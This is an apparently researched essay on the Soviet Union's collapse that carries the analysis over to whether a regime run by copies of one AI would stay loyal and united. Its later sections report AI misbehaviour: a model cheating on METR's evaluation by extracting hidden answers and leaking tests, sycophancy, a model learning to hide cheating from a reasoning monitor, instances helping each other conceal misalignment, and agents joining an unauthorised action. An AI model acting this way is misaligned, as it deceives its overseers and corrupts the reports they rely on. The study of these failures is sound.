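In the late 1970s, Soviet planners wanted 6 million tons of raw cotton a year from Uzbekistan. Riccardo Mario Cucciolla's thesis, *The crisis of Soviet power in Central Asia* (2017), says the republic's leaders had to meet this target by any means to keep their political standing. The Los Angeles Times' *New Uzbek Anti-Corruption Arrests Told* reports that officials allegedly inflated the amounts planted, harvested and sold. They also allegedly diverted money meant for irrigation and warehouses, and bribes passed back and forth to cover it up.

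Cucciolla (2017) reports in *Legitimation through Self‑Victimization* that Moscow was paying for 270,000 to 340,000 tons of nonexistent cotton a year, about 5% of the target. The fraud took almost 4 billion roubles between 1976 and 1983, or about half a billion a year, which was a lot for the people who shared it but little for a superpower.

The attempt to clean up the fraud may have done more political damage than the fraud itself. Moscow had let local leaders run Uzbekistan in return for loyalty and cotton. Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader in 1982, began investigations that eventually involved more than 20,000 people. By January 1985, 40 of the republic's 65 provincial party secretaries had lost their posts. Moscow later sent in hundreds of officials, most of them Russian, to replace Uzbeks. Many Uzbeks thought Moscow had broken the old bargain. The press also accused two leading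 investigators of extorting confessions, including by torture.

Islam Karimov, who took over the republic's Communist Party in 1989, replaced Moscow's appointees with Uzbeks. He later presented the affair as colonial persecution, which helped him justify independence. Moscow had learned the truth about the cotton, but in doing so it had made enemies of many of the officials who governed the republic on its behalf.

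### From reform to dissolution

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| 1986 | The price of oil collapses |
| June 1987 | A new law gives enterprise managers more freedom from the plan |
| November 1988 | Estonia declares that its laws override Soviet ones |
| March 1989 | Many voters can choose between rival candidates for a new parliament |
| July 1989 | Coal miners strike, and the government makes concessions |
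| Late 1989 | Communist governments fall across Eastern Europe |
| March 1990 | The Communist Party gives up its legal monopoly of power, and Lithuania declares independence |
| June 1990 | Russia and Uzbekistan declare sovereignty |
| January 1991 | Soviet troops kill civilians in Lithuania but do not regain control |
| August 1991 | Hardliners attempt a coup, which fails in three days |
| 1 December 1991 | About 90% of voters in Ukraine choose independence |
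| 8 December 1991 | The leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declare that the Soviet Union no longer exists |
| 25 December 1991 | Gorbachev resigns |

### Coercion and compliance

Output per head was still growing slowly in 1989, but real incomes then fell by a third in four years. Harrison explains this sudden change with a game between a dictator and workers. The dictator decides whether to pay for monitoring, which prevents theft and lets him reward hard work and punish shirking. The workers then decide how hard to work. The system lasts as long as some reward is big enough to make the workers work and small enough that the dictator would rather pay it.

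Suppose hard work adds f = 100 to output and costs workers e = 50 in effort. Without monitoring, they would steal s = 20. Punishment costs them p = 30, and it costs the dictator q = 90 in lost output, because it moves skilled people into jobs where they produce less. The dictator values next year at D = 90% of this year, and the workers value it at W = 50%. If monitoring costs m, and m is more than s, a reward r works when workers fear punishment if

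e − p < r < D(f + s − m).

If workers no longer expect punishment, they can strike in the hope that the dictator will give up monitoring as well. To prevent this, the reward has to cover all their effort and the theft they could look forward to. The dictator, for his part, has to count the cost of breaking a strike. The condition becomes

e + Ws < r < f + s − m − q(1/D − 1).

| Cost of monitoring | Rewards that work if workers fear punishment | Rewards that work if they do not |
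|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 to 72 | 60 to 70 |
| 60 | 20 to 54 | None, since workers want 60 and the dictator would pay at most 50 |

When monitoring costs 60, the system is profitable for the dictator only while nobody tests him. Harrison thinks the Soviet Union was in this position by the late 1980s. Stalin's reputation for brutality had protected his successors, but repeated economic reforms weakened that reputation. When Gorbachev's government rewarded the strikers of 1989 instead of punishing them, workers everywhere learned that they could demand more or do less.

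The timing supports Harrison, but his evidence that monitoring had come to take more resources is indirect. The share of public employees in administration stayed at about 2% for decades. He relies instead on Communist Party membership, because party members checked on managers in every workplace. Membership rose from under 1% of adults in the early 1920s to 9% in the late 1980s, but people also joined the party to advance their careers, so these figures may overstate the growth of monitoring.

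### A run on the state

Soviet officials could take more state property than workers could. In *Stealing the State* (1998), Steven Solnick argued that the Soviet system suffered the equivalent of a bank run. Moscow's control over its officials was already weak before Gorbachev, and once reforms began, they seized the assets they were supposed to manage. Solnick rejected the view that deadlock at the top or revolution from below brought the system down. In one of his cases, local branches of the Communist Youth League gained the right to run businesses in the late 1980s, and some of their managers became rich.

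A depositor who trusts a bank may still join a run on it, because the last people in the queue get nothing. Officials faced a similar choice. Suppose an official can seize an asset worth 10, the punishment costs 50, and the centre can catch and punish only five officials a year. If n officials seize assets, each faces a 5/n chance of punishment and gains on average

10(1 − 5/n) − 50(5/n) = 10 − 300/n.

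If ten officials steal, each loses 20 on average. If 100 steal, each gains 7. Stealing becomes worthwhile once more than 30 officials join in, so a rumour that many others are about to steal can start a run. This can happen even if every official would have preferred the old system to continue. A loyal official who waits may also go unrewarded because his ministry no longer exists.

The centre could stop a run by severely punishing the first few officials, but only if it noticed them in time. False reports made them harder to notice, because officials who had spent years hiding cotton or machinery from Moscow already knew how to hide a theft.

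### Hidden preferences

The economist Timur Kuran explained in *Now Out of Never* (1991) why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. People who dislike a regime but fear punishment pretend to support it, which Kuran calls preference falsification. Each person has a threshold, the amount of open opposition they would need to see before joining in. Because people don't reveal their thresholds, neither the rulers nor their opponents know how close a revolt is.

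Suppose each of ten officials will openly defect once a certain number of the others have, and these thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first official defects, nobody follows, and the regime looks secure. Now suppose one official quarrels with his boss, and his threshold drops from 2 to 1. He joins the first, which brings in the official whose threshold is still 2, and so on until all ten have defected. The average threshold fell only from 4.6 to 4.5. An opinion poll would barely have detected the change even if everyone had answered honestly, and officials who feared punishment would not have.

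In the August coup of 1991, much depended on what people expected others to do. The plotters formally controlled the army and the KGB, the security service. But commanders hesitated, and an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Once it was clear that the troops would not fight, officials had little reason to keep supporting the plotters.

Kuran's theory is hard to test because nobody can measure thresholds before a revolt. It also doesn't imply that most Soviet citizens secretly hated the system. Harrison cites surveys in which even emigrants, who had little to fear, remained loyal to some basic Soviet values. Under Gorbachev, most people told pollsters they favoured a market economy in principle but still wanted state-owned heavy industry and guaranteed jobs. Solnick's account fits this evidence better because the officials he describes did not need to hate the system to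 abandon it.

### Nationalism, oil and Gorbachev

The strikes and the seizure of assets do not explain why the state broke into fifteen republics. The political scientist Mark Beissinger argued in *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* (2002) that nationalist protest spread from one republic to another. When protesters in one republic succeeded, others copied them and learned what Moscow would tolerate. The republics already had their own borders, parliaments and party organisations, so their leaders could take over a working government.

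This explanation fits the Baltic republics best. In Central Asia, Cucciolla says, separation was largely unforeseen, and Uzbekistan's leaders were unprepared for it and not particularly keen on it. They adopted nationalism as the centre weakened. The breakup also doesn't explain the economic collapse very well. If broken trade links had been the main cause, small republics that depended on trade should have suffered more than Russia, and Harrison finds very weak evidence that they did.

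Other writers emphasise oil. According to the newsletter essay *From Communism to Oligarchy*, oil earned the Soviet Union more than half of its foreign currency, which paid for imported wheat and machinery. When the price collapsed in 1986, the government had less to spend on keeping people loyal. By Harrison's figures, the budget deficit rose from 4.6% of state spending in 1985 to 11.4% in 1986 and 19.2% in 1988. Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign also reduced tax revenue in those years, so oil can't account for the whole increase. Output kept growing for three years after oil prices fell. The loss of oil money probably left the state weaker when the strikes came, but it did not make officials and workers disobey.

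Gorbachev's choices probably mattered more to the timing. The economist Vladimir Kontorovich, whom Harrison quotes, thought the Soviet system might have survived if Andropov had lived longer. Andropov punished lax work more strictly from 1983, and effort improved for a few years. Harrison accepts that Gorbachev made mistakes, but argues that nobody reversed them because restoring obedience would have required harsher punishment and closer monitoring than before, and the system no longer produced enough to pay for them.

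Gorbachev could have delayed the collapse by punishing the first strikers and the first officials who stole. After 1989 he had much less chance of stopping it, since people had seen others disobey and profit. Nationalist movements then gave officials in the republics another government to serve.

### What AI subordinates would report

An AI official would have no career to protect, so it would not need to report nonexistent cotton. A ruler could question it at any time, or ask several copies separately about the same harvest and compare their answers. If it wanted only what the regime wanted, it would have no hidden preferences to reveal and no reason to seize assets when others did.

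AI workers would also remove most of the conflict between ruler and workers in Harrison's game. If effort were no burden to them and they did not steal, e and s would both be zero, and they would work without rewards or fear. The regime would only need their work to be worth more than the cost of monitoring it. But Harrison assumes that a ruler who pays for monitoring sees the true output, and AI developers who monitor their systems can't always see it.

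In June 2026 METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In others it submitted work that secretly revealed the tests METR would use to score it.

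| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left it with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. A planner who threw out every suspicious harvest report would likewise know least about the places with the most fraud.

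The model had no bonus to gain from cheating. Developers train models by reinforcing behaviour that scores well, which can include cheating. METR adds that the wording of tasks and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on its private information, though METR says the company's review did not change them.

Models also learn to please people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users. The company later said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training had weakened the safeguards against flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better, so a developer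 who trained on such ratings would get more flattery.

A ruler who retrained his AI advisers whenever he disliked their reports would likewise train them to tell him what he wanted to hear. Suppose a falsely cheerful report scores one point more than an honest one if nobody checks it, and nine points less if a check exposes it. Training then rewards honesty only if the regime exposes more than 10% of the false reports. The regime could easily expose false reports about cotton by weighing the cotton. It would struggle to check reports on whether a province was content or whether a reform would work in twenty years, and those might be the reports it most needed to be accurate.

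Punishing visible dishonesty can make further dishonesty harder to detect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing in its reasoning that it intended to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model learned to stop stating its intention but kept cheating. METR therefore found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI did not train against its written reasoning. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.

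OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another instance to hide evidence of misalignment. Copies that helped one another in this way could deceive a ruler who compared their answers, just as the mill director, by signing, deceived anyone who compared his records with the farm's. But METR's test and the reported incidents do not show that models would keep up a conspiracy for years, as Uzbek officials did.

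### Knowledge that nobody can state

Even honest subordinates might be unable to tell a planner everything he needed to know. Goldstein and Salib distinguish aggregating information, which computers have made much easier, from eliciting it. They draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that people's knowledge is dispersed across the economy. Much of it is also tacit, meaning people use it without being able to put it into words.

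For example, a tenant may not be able to say how much an extra room is worth to her. If one flat costs 800 a month and one with an extra room costs 900, her choice shows whether the room is worth 100 to her. Prices combine millions of such choices, and no participant needs to understand the whole economy. Goldstein and Salib also describe a stronger view, from Hayek's 1968 work, that this information may not exist until someone faces a real price and chooses. If so, a planner could not collect it in advance, even if every report were honest.

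They add that even a planner with all the information might do no better than a market. In standard economic theory, a competitive market without failures such as monopoly or pollution reaches a point where nobody can gain unless someone else loses, so a planner could not improve the outcome for everyone.

Their argument is weaker when the workers are AI systems, because a planner can copy them. Suppose a factory needs to know how an AI engineer would trade steel against electricity. The planner could run 1,000 copies of the engineer, each with a different pair of prices, and record what each one ordered. The engineer would not have to explain its judgement. This would meet even the stronger version of Hayek's argument, because the copies would actually make the choices.

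But the planner would still be using prices to get the information, so it would have replaced private ownership but not the price system. The number of price combinations also grows quickly with the number of materials. Twenty materials with ten possible prices each have 10²⁰ combinations. The planner could test only a few at a time and raise the price of whatever ran short, which is roughly what a market does.

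Reading an engineer's internal states might save some of these trials, if the planner had tools that could interpret them reliably. It would not reveal facts the engineer had never learned, such as a crack in a distant pipe. The planner would also need to know what human consumers wanted, and it could not copy them. It could learn this from what they bought in shops, but then it would be relying on a market again. A regime that did not care what people wanted would need to know much less.

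Goldstein and Salib say the Soviet Union failed spectacularly to aggregate information. Yet by Harrison's figures, Soviet output per head rose fivefold between 1928 and 1987, despite poor information and much waste. Bad planning can keep a country poor for a long time without bringing down its government. False reports about the loyalty of its own systems would probably be a greater danger to an AI regime than bad planning.

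## Whether copies of one AI would split into factions

Soviet officials abandoned the state because each had something of his own to gain. If a regime filled its offices with copies of one AI, the copies would all start with the same goals. They would have no obvious reason to quarrel unless each wanted something only one of them could have, as when two princes both want the throne.

### Shulman's superorganisms

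Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that copies of whole-brain emulations could stay united. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will each sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

The sacrifice members of a superorganism would usually make is deletion. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy whenever a short job came up, and delete the copy afterwards. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape, while a member of a superorganism would accept deletion. Shulman thinks using copies this way could raise output severalfold on quick tasks, so superorganisms would tend to drive other emulations out of a competitive market.

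The same procedure could supply loyal officials. In Shulman's version, copies of one saved state would staff the army, bureaucracy and police, and they would be tested and reset much as Forethought later proposed. He suggests there might be one such copy for every other resident.

Troops made up of copies of one AI would not mutiny over casualties. Shulman imagines a surprise attack that destroys an enemy but kills 90% of the attacker's population. Self-interested people would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism of AI copies would regard the loss as no worse than its everyday deletions, since it could soon run new copies on new hardware.

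Some minds might accept deletion because they think a copy's survival is as good as their own. Shulman cites a survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards saying the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might accept deletion for a cause. A soldier willing to die once for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, if other copies of her carried on her commitments. Copies that accept deletion for either reason could still disagree about which of them should give the orders.

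### A goal about the world and a goal about oneself

MacAskill gives the example of a state run by copies of Stalin, and a variant in which Stalin trains an AGI to imitate his personality closely. Factions could form in both cases. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that human goals are partly "agent-relative", meaning that they refer to the person who has them. Copies of one brain could therefore come into conflict, because each would pursue its own happiness.

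Suppose two copies run a government together, and its programme is worth 100 if they keep the peace. If one attacks and the other does not resist, the attacker takes full control, and the damage reduces the programme's value to 90. If both attack, the war reduces it to 60, and each has an even chance of winning. A copy with a goal about the world wants the programme to succeed, whoever is in charge, while a copy with a goal about itself wants to hold power, so it counts only its own share.

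| Choices | Value to A and B if each wants the programme to succeed | Value to A and B if each wants to hold power |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 100 and 100 | 50 and 50 |
| A attacks, B does not | 90 and 90 | 90 and 0 |
| B attacks, A does not | 90 and 90 | 0 and 90 |
| Both attack | 60 and 60 | 30 and 30 |

If both copies want the programme to succeed, A does better by keeping the peace than by attacking, both when B keeps the peace (100 against 90) and when B attacks (90 against 60). If each copy wants power for itself, A does better by attacking, both when B keeps the peace (90 against 50) and when B attacks (30 against 0). B reasons in the same way, so they fight and get 30 each, although both would have preferred the 50 they would get from peace. A commenter on *Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson's 2011 reply to Shulman, similarly argues that if every emulation believed the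 individual is paramount, they would all share a value and still not make much of a superorganism.

A real Stalin would presumably care about both his programme and his power. In this example, a copy that gives its own power more than 20% of the weight would attack a peaceful partner, but it would fight back against an attacker only if that weight were above 50%. If the weight were between 20% and 50%, whichever copy moved first would take over in a coup and the other would give way, so the state would stay whole.

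Identical copies might avoid the fight if each expected the other to reach the same decision. Each would then get 50 from peace or 30 from war, so both would choose peace. This reasoning works best when the copies are in the same position. If A commanded the army and B ran the tax office, A would have little reason to think B's choice would match its own.

Shulman suggests that even a selfish founder would want unselfish copies. If A expects to be succeeded by B and C and cares equally about both, A does best if each of them also cares equally about both. A could use training to bring this about before making them. But this assumes that A cares only about its successors. A Stalin who stayed in office alongside his copies would want them to have his memories but care about him more than about themselves, as servants would.

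Forethought prefers to avoid the problem by designing new AI systems, which should give the designer more control over their goals than copying a human brain would. It also expects such systems to arrive before brain emulations. However, today's language models learn largely from human writing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists undesirable dispositions learned from human data among the dangers of systems with many agents. A designer who wanted unity would have to check that the AI had not picked up a wish for power or survival from its training text.

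### Hanson's reply

Hanson thinks shared values help cooperation less than Shulman supposes, because agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. He also doubts that a regime could keep the values identical. He reads Shulman as treating a mind's values as a small file that takes almost no effort to install everywhere. If values are closely tied to the rest of the mind, they may change as each part of a large system adapts to its own circumstances, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort.

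He points out that values are more uniform within one brain than across a species, and within a firm than across a nation. This pattern is a better guide to how alike copies of an AI would stay than to how alike they would start. A million copies begin as alike as two, but in a million different posts they will have very different experiences.

Shulman's remedy is to keep every copy's life short. Hanson objects that this would slow innovation. If a regime sent one copy to run a port and another to run a mine, it would have two experts after five years but might have no easy way to merge them into one mind. A single version good enough for both jobs could be much worse at each than the expert in that job.

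Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade could provide most of the cooperation Shulman wants. A copy could agree to the terms of its life before it existed, including that it would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. This might work well for engineers and traders, but it would not restrain two copies that commanded the army, because they would be the ones enforcing the contracts.

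### Conflict, drift and miscoordination

Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" for failures to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and "conflict" for failures among agents with different goals. They define a goal as the outcome an agent wants, so two copies that each want to be the ruler are in conflict, even though the same description fits both. Agents that start with the same goal can also drift toward different ones.

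| Failure | Example in a regime | Would using copies of one model prevent it? | Would a reset cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict of aims | Two copies each want to command the army | Not if the goal refers to the copy itself | No, because the saved state has the same goal |
| Drift | A copy sent to run a province comes to put the province first | Only at the start | Yes, but the copy loses what it has learned |
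| Miscoordination | Two loyal copies guard the same pass and leave another open | No, and it may make this more likely | Not unless the fault lies in what they have learned |

Copying can make miscoordination more likely because identical minds tend to make identical choices. If two copies have to guard two mountain passes and can't communicate, both may read the same report and go to the northern pass. The same tendency would help them if they had to meet at one of the passes. The regime could number its copies in advance and send the odd ones north and the even ones south, but it would need such a rule for every situation in which they might lose contact.

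Even if no copy has drifted, loyal copies may attack each other because they suspect drift. In the two-copy example, suppose A cares only about the programme but thinks there is a chance d that B has drifted and would use its power to end the programme. Keeping the peace is then worth 100(1 − d) to A, and attacking is worth 90, so A attacks if d is above 10%. An inspection could prevent the attack by reducing A's suspicion. If d starts at 15%, and B passes an inspection that catches 58% of disloyal systems and wrongly accuses 5% of loyal ones, d falls to about 7% and A keeps the peace.

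If A attacks anyway, a loyal B should give way unless it thinks A has probably drifted. But B might well think so, since an attack is a sign of drift.

### Experiments on goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested how well AI agents keep to a goal. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave each a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agents then came under pressure from news stories and stakeholder emails to pursue a competing goal, such as profit, but were not ordered to change.

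The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget that goes to suitable stocks. If an agent invests 80% of its budget in low-emission companies without pressure and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. Arike and colleagues ran each test 20 times with different random choices of messages. Agents briefly instructed to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37, and those briefly instructed to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A more forceful instruction, which made the assigned goal the agent's only one, reduced drift significantly in every case. The messages most effective at causing drift appealed for help, for example for pensioners.

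A harder test more closely resembles the position of an official on a temporary mission. The agents first had to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to reducing emissions. All four drifted more after longer missions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64, by which time it had processed more than 90,000 tokens, and in 240 runs it never put new money into the wrong stocks. Its only lapse was sometimes failing to sell those it already held. The other models were also worse at undoing earlier choices than at making correct new ones. A copy that a regime had sent to put down a revolt might likewise stop arresting people on time but fail to release those it had already imprisoned.

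Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by changing the contents of the agents' records. A long stretch of meaningless text caused little drift, so length alone was not the main cause. When they replaced the agents' own past replies with nonsense, the agents became more likely to keep producing nonsense. This suggests that agents imitate their past behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

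They also had models take over each other's records. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never put money into the wrong stocks when continuing its own record, but it put some there when continuing one that GPT-4o mini had begun. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Sonnet's record than when it continued its own. Most of the differences were too small to rule out chance, but they matter for Shulman's remedy. If a fresh copy has to read its predecessor's files to do the job, it may pick up bad habits from them.

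These results cannot show how fast an AI regime's goals would drift. The models date from 2024, and Sonnet did so well that Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare later models. The goals also came from written instructions, whereas a regime would presumably train its goals into the model.

### Experiments on coordination

Groups of copies can agree on simple matters without a leader. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a group of 24 copies of one model. Each agent picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five rounds, and its instructions did not mention a group. Three of the four models tested settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round, and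 the fourth took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

The groups favoured certain letters even when single agents did not. With only Q and M to choose from, a fresh copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with having no preference. A preference for M appeared after two failures. An agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this pushed whole groups towards M.

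Such a bias could be useful to a regime, because provinces that had lost contact might still arrive at the same convention. It could also cause inspectors who tested copies one at a time to miss what a thousand of them would do together.

Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had long agreed on one letter and added agents that always used the other. Among 48 copies of Llama 3, as few as one agent (2%) could convert all the rest, while with Llama 2 it took as much as 67% of the group. Experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%. The threshold depended on the letter, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned one of the two letters without outside pressure. If the same happened with something more important than letters, an enemy might need to corrupt only a few copies to change how the others behaved.

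Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may simply be remembering a well-known game from their training data, and that nobody can tell this apart from the claimed effect in these results. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the strength and direction of the bias differ between models, which memory alone can't easily explain. The dispute matters more for a crisis that no training text describes than for familiar problems, where copies can agree by remembering the same answer.

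Agents do much worse when they have to divide up a complicated job. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 records from seven multi-agent systems and identified 14 kinds of failure. The systems failed between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. A single agent might have failed some of those tasks too, so the figures do not measure coordination alone. But changing how the agents worked together, while keeping the same model, improved results by up to 15.6%, so at least some of the failures came from how the agents were organised.

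Loyal agents can also agree too easily. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents case studies of agents that estimated probabilities together. In one group, the agents criticized each other's views, which led them to abandon a correct minority view. In another, each agent passed its work to the next, and the later ones gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. A regime's copies might dismiss a correct warning of an invasion from a single border post, even though they all wanted to stop the invasion.

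Nobody yet knows how common such failures are. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a more recent classification, covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it does not show how often discussion corrects a mistake.

### When agents unite against their instructions

A ruler also has to fear collusion among copies. Hammond and colleagues use the word for unwanted cooperation between agents, as when competing sellers fix prices. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test had joined an unauthorised action, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The rest had not, although most of the agents ran on the same internal model.

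That is evidence against the idea that copies must all act together. It is weaker evidence of factions, because an agent can stay out of an action without opposing it. The agents also had different tasks, which may explain why only some joined.

A state could be more likely to break up if only part of its AI army defected than if all of it did. If every copy changed sides at once, the ruler would fall, but the state would still have one army and could stay whole. If 58% changed sides and the rest resisted, the state would have two armies. Making the copies more alike would reduce the risk of civil war but increase the risk that any revolt included all of them.

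### Testing a regime built for unity

Nobody designed the agents in these experiments to form a united government. Most got their goals from only a few lines of instructions, and their designers had not spent years training them to work together. A regime could give its copies a goal about the world, train them in groups and reject any model whose copies quarrelled. The failure rates in present systems are therefore weak evidence of how often its copies would fail.

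The experiments are more useful for learning how unity can break down. They show that copies of one model can settle on habits that no single copy had, and that an agent's record can lead it to depart from its instructions. A regime would have to test for both. If a central authority interpreted the regime's goals, as Forethought prefers, inspectors would mainly have to check that each copy intended to obey that authority. But any copies that wanted power would then have a reason to fight over who controlled it.

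Present experiments also give the agents little to fight over. A copy of Claude loses nothing by giving up its favourite letter, but giving up an army may end any chance of getting what it wants. Researchers could make the test harder by giving some copies lasting control of resources, telling them that others had drifted, and cutting the connection between them. They could run this thousands of times with 200 copies, but a group of millions might behave differently, and a regime could not test a split among all its copies without building a second regime.

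## Outside rivals and regimes without them

Copies of an AI that would never split on their own might still split with outside help. Foreign enemies have broken up many states without conquering them, by backing people inside who wanted to leave or take over.

### Breaking a state from outside

Funding, harbouring and sponsoring rebels is one of the most common strategies states use against foreign enemies, according to the political science article *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*. The article also says that wars between national armies have become rarer and less severe since 1945, and that governments now face a greater threat from internal challengers than from other governments.

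Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, far too few to defeat the Aztecs alone. He won over coastal towns that resented paying tribute to the empire, and then Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded but never conquered. When the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital in 1520, the survivors recovered in Tlaxcala. They returned with tens of thousands of native allies, and Texcoco, one of the empire's three ruling cities, changed sides. The capital, which smallpox had already weakened, fell in August 1521.

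France began secretly sending arms to the American rebels in 1776 through a fake trading company. It recognised the United States and joined the war in 1778, and in 1781 its fleet cut off the British army at Yorktown. Britain lost the thirteen colonies and some other territory, including Florida, but kept most of its empire.

In April 1917 the German government let Vladimir Lenin and about thirty companions travel by train through Germany from Switzerland to Russia, because it expected him to work against the Russian war effort. The tsar had already abdicated. Lenin's party took power in November and stopped fighting Germany. In February 1918 Germany signed a separate peace with a breakaway government in Ukraine, and in March it forced Russia to give up land with at least a quarter of its people. Historians still dispute how much German money Lenin's party received.

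West Germany weakened East Germany mainly by being richer and freer, and by granting citizenship to any East German who arrived. Nearly three million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in September 1989, tens of thousands more East Germans left within weeks, and their state ceased to exist a year later. Forethought cites Caplan's argument that Soviet party members also lost faith in their system because they saw richer and happier societies abroad.

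Under the earlier loyalty condition, a governor stays loyal if loyalty is worth at least pR − (1 − p)C. These four kinds of pressure affect different terms of that condition.

| Outside help | Example | Effect on the governor's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Money and arms | French aid to the American rebels | Raises p, the chance of success |
| Refuge | Tlaxcala's shelter for Cortés | Lowers C, the cost of failure |
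| Recognition | Germany's treaty with Ukraine | Raises R, the prize, because a recognised government can borrow and sign treaties |
| A better life elsewhere | West Germany | Lowers V, the value of loyalty |

Suppose a governor would gain 100 from a successful revolt (R) and lose 50 from a failed one (C), the chance of success (p) is 0.3, and loyalty is worth 25 to him. The expected value of a revolt is then −5. Foreign arms that raise p to 0.4 would increase that value to 10, and a promise of refuge that cuts C to 20 would increase it to 16. Neither is enough by itself to make him revolt, but with both, a revolt is worth 28, and he rebels.

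### Which rebels find a sponsor

A state that sponsors rebels has its own principal-agent problem. The Americans had promised France not to make a separate peace, but in 1782 they agreed terms with Britain without consulting the French. Lenin's government gave Germany the peace it wanted, then used its embassy in Berlin to help German revolutionaries.

Salehyan, Gleditsch and Cunningham (2011), in *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups*, used this problem to explain why only some rebels find sponsors. A state must be willing to offer support, and the rebels must be willing to accept its conditions. They found that moderately strong groups were the most likely to have a sponsor. Suppose foreign aid would raise a weak group's chance of winning from 1% to 4%, a moderately strong group's from 30% to 55%, and a strong group's from 85% to 90%. The sponsor gains most by backing the moderately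 strong group, and the strong group has little reason to take orders in return for five percentage points. Support was also more likely when the rebels had kin or sympathisers abroad, when the government had an international rival, and when the government itself received foreign help.

The effect of sponsorship on civil wars is harder to measure. Rubin and Malone (2024), in *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War*, note that researchers consider foreign support critical to how intense civil wars become, how long they last and how they end. But most data on armed groups cover only those already fighting a substantial civil war, so they cannot show whether support helps to start one. If 30 of 100 sponsored groups and 10 of 100 unsponsored groups went on to fight a civil war, a list of civil wars would contain 40 groups, three-quarters of them sponsored. It would leave out the other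 160, so it could not show that sponsored groups were three times as likely to go to war. Even data on all 200 groups would not prove that sponsorship caused the difference, because states prefer to back groups that look capable of fighting.

### What a rival could offer an AI

An AI regime that ruled only one country would still have to worry about its human population, since a rival could arm them, shelter them or treat its own people better. The regime could make human rebels much less dangerous by giving humans no part in its army or power supply.

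A rival would find it harder to recruit an AI regime's officials if they wanted nothing for themselves, because it could not tempt them with money or safety. The rival might still persuade them. If the regime had designed its officials to care about its citizens' prosperity, and people in a neighbouring country became twice as rich, the officials could conclude that the neighbour would serve that goal better than their own ruler did. A designer could prevent this by making them loyal to the regime whatever it achieved, but then they would also stay loyal to a ruler who was ruining the country.

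An AI regime would face a new danger, because a rival could steal the weights of its officials. Germany could send only one Lenin to Russia, but a rival with the weights could run as many copies of the officials as it liked. It could search for messages that made the copies disobey, then send those messages to the originals. It could also alter a copy and try to slip it into the regime's network as a loyal official.

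### Three regimes without a serious rival

A world government would have no foreign enemies to do any of this. No state has ever ruled the world, but a few have had no serious foreign rival for most of their existence.

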